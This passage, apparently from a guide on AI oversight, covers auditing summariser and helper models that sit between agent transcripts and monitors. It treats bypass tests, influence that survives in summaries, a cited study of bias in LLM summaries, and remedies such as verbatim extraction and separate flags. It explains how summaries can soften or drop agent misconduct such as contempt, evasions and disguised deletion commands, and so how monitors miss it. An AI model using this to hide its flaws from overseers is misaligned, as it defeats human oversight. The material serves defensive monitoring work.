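Bypass tests also work on live data, where nobody knows the right answers in advance. Suppose a company sends 5,000 transcripts to its monitor, each in raw and summarized form. The monitor flags 30 in both forms, 18 only when raw and 6 only when summarized. People need to read only the 24 disagreements to learn which form is better. If 14 of the 18 and 2 of the 6 turn out to be real flaws, using summaries loses 14 detections and gains 2. The comparison can't reveal flaws that the monitor missed in both forms, which is another reason to keep reading random raw records.

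In a pipeline with several steps, the builder can bypass one step at a time to find where a flaw disappears. This can mislead if two steps remove the same flaw. In the refund example, bypassing the first helper model would restore the exact deletion command, but the second might still describe it as a repair. If no single bypass restores the flaw, the builder should try bypassing two steps together.

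### Influence that no reader notices

A flaw can disappear from a summary and still affect whoever reads it. This happened with the summaries of hostile Reddit threads, and the sub-threshold propagation gap measured their effect on later replies. Judges who look for flaws can't detect this influence, so the builder has to look for changes in decisions.

Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, designed a test of this sort to find out whether summaries treat people differently. They began with 70 short requests, such as an application for a mortgage, each with arguments for and against. They made many versions of every request, changing only the person's age, gender and background, or using a name that implied them. The test then had three stages:

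1. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o summarised each version.
2. A program masked any words in the summary that revealed the person's age, gender or background.
3. The model read the masked summary and decided whether to approve the request, and the researchers recorded the probability of a "Yes".

If the summariser had described some groups more favourably, the decisions would have differed between groups even though the reader couldn't see who the person was. The only significant difference was by age, in GPT-3.5's English summaries, and with so many comparisons it may have been chance. When the same models decided on the original requests, they showed clear preferences by age, gender and background.

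This is only partly reassuring about those summaries. The requests averaged 120 words, so the models had little to leave out, and both models are now old. The comparison also can't detect a change that affects every group equally. The summaries were more neutral in tone than the originals, and the published statistical models suggest that decisions shifted a good deal, whether because of tone or something else. For a 65-year-old European-American man, they imply that GPT-4o's chance of approving an English request was about 88% with the original and 49% with the masked summary. The masking may explain part of the drop, but anyone who uses this design should still compare decisions on summaries with decisions on the originals, as well as comparing the groups.

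The same method can test for other flaws. In an invented example, a company writes 100 pairs of agent conversations that are identical except that one version of each contains an insult. It summarises all 200, masks words such as "heated" and "hostile" in the summaries, and asks another agent to read each one and decide whether to approve the code change under discussion. The agent approves 70 changes from the polite versions and 52 from the insulting ones. It approves 26 changes only in the polite version and 8 only in the insulting version, so McNemar's statistic is (26 − 8)² / 34, or about 9.5, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. The summaries are passing on the insult's effect, even if judges can't find a trace of it. If they can't, an overseer who reads only the summary will see that a change was rejected but not why.

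### What to do after a failed audit

The company with the contempt problem has several options, and it makes sense to try the cheaper ones first.

The company could easily change the prompt to tell the summariser to report every insult and every question the assistant avoided. A similar instruction to keep caveats and comparisons helped in the study of company filings. Vague requests for accuracy are less likely to work, because a summary can be accurate and still leave out contempt.

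If the model still softens what it reports, the company can switch to extracting the important passages verbatim. An evasive answer is hard to describe but easy to recognise when the original question and reply appear side by side. The exact sentence is usually enough to show contempt.

A third option is to pass a separate flag alongside the text. A detector reads the raw transcript and attaches a label such as "contempt, turn 14" to the summary, in a field that the summariser can't edit. The overseer's screen or the next program in the pipeline then has to act on the flag, or it will go unused, like the ordering agent's 125 notes.

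For some flaws, none of this will be good enough. The company can then skip the step for that type of flaw and send the raw transcript to the overseer. It needs a way to detect those transcripts, but a crude detector with many false alarms will do, because handling a false alarm takes only the time needed to read one transcript. This suits threats, where a missing detail can matter a great deal.

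The last option is to remove the step. This is the right choice if a bypass test shows that overseers do at least as well without it, unless the step is there to protect privacy or to spare human readers.

| Audit result | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| The summary omits the flaw, but a more specific request brings it back | Change the prompt |
| The summary mentions the flaw but makes it sound milder | Copy the exact passage |
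| The flaw survives only in some summaries, and a detector finds it reliably in the raw text | Attach a separate flag |
| Losing even a few cases would be serious | Bypass the step for that type |
| Overseers do as well or better with raw records | Remove the step |
| Judges can't find the flaw in the raw records either | Fix the judging before changing the step |

After any change, the company should repeat the audit with new examples, since a prompt written to fix 34 failures may do little to prevent others. It should also retest the types that passed, because fixing one flaw can introduce another. When researchers fine-tuned a model to stop adding reasons to French citizens' opinions, it began to oversimplify the opinions instead.

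The audit also needs repeating whenever the helper model, its prompt, the monitor or the kind of data changes, including a move to a new language. Otherwise, the results can be very misleading. Suppose the company replaces its summariser and the share of flagged transcripts falls from 0.8% to 0.5%. With the old sensitivity of 60%, the corrected rate appears to have halved, from 1.0% to 0.5%. But if the new summariser loses more flaws and the true sensitivity is now 30%, the corrected rate is still 1.0% and the agents' behaviour has not changed. Fiedler found a real comparison in which reusing one model's error rates for another led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

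Providers sometimes update models without much notice, so a regular check is worthwhile even when the company has changed nothing. The company can plant a few flaws in the live pipeline every week and record how many remain in the output. Each planted flaw needs a hidden identifier so that staff can remove it before anyone counts incidents or trains a model on the data.
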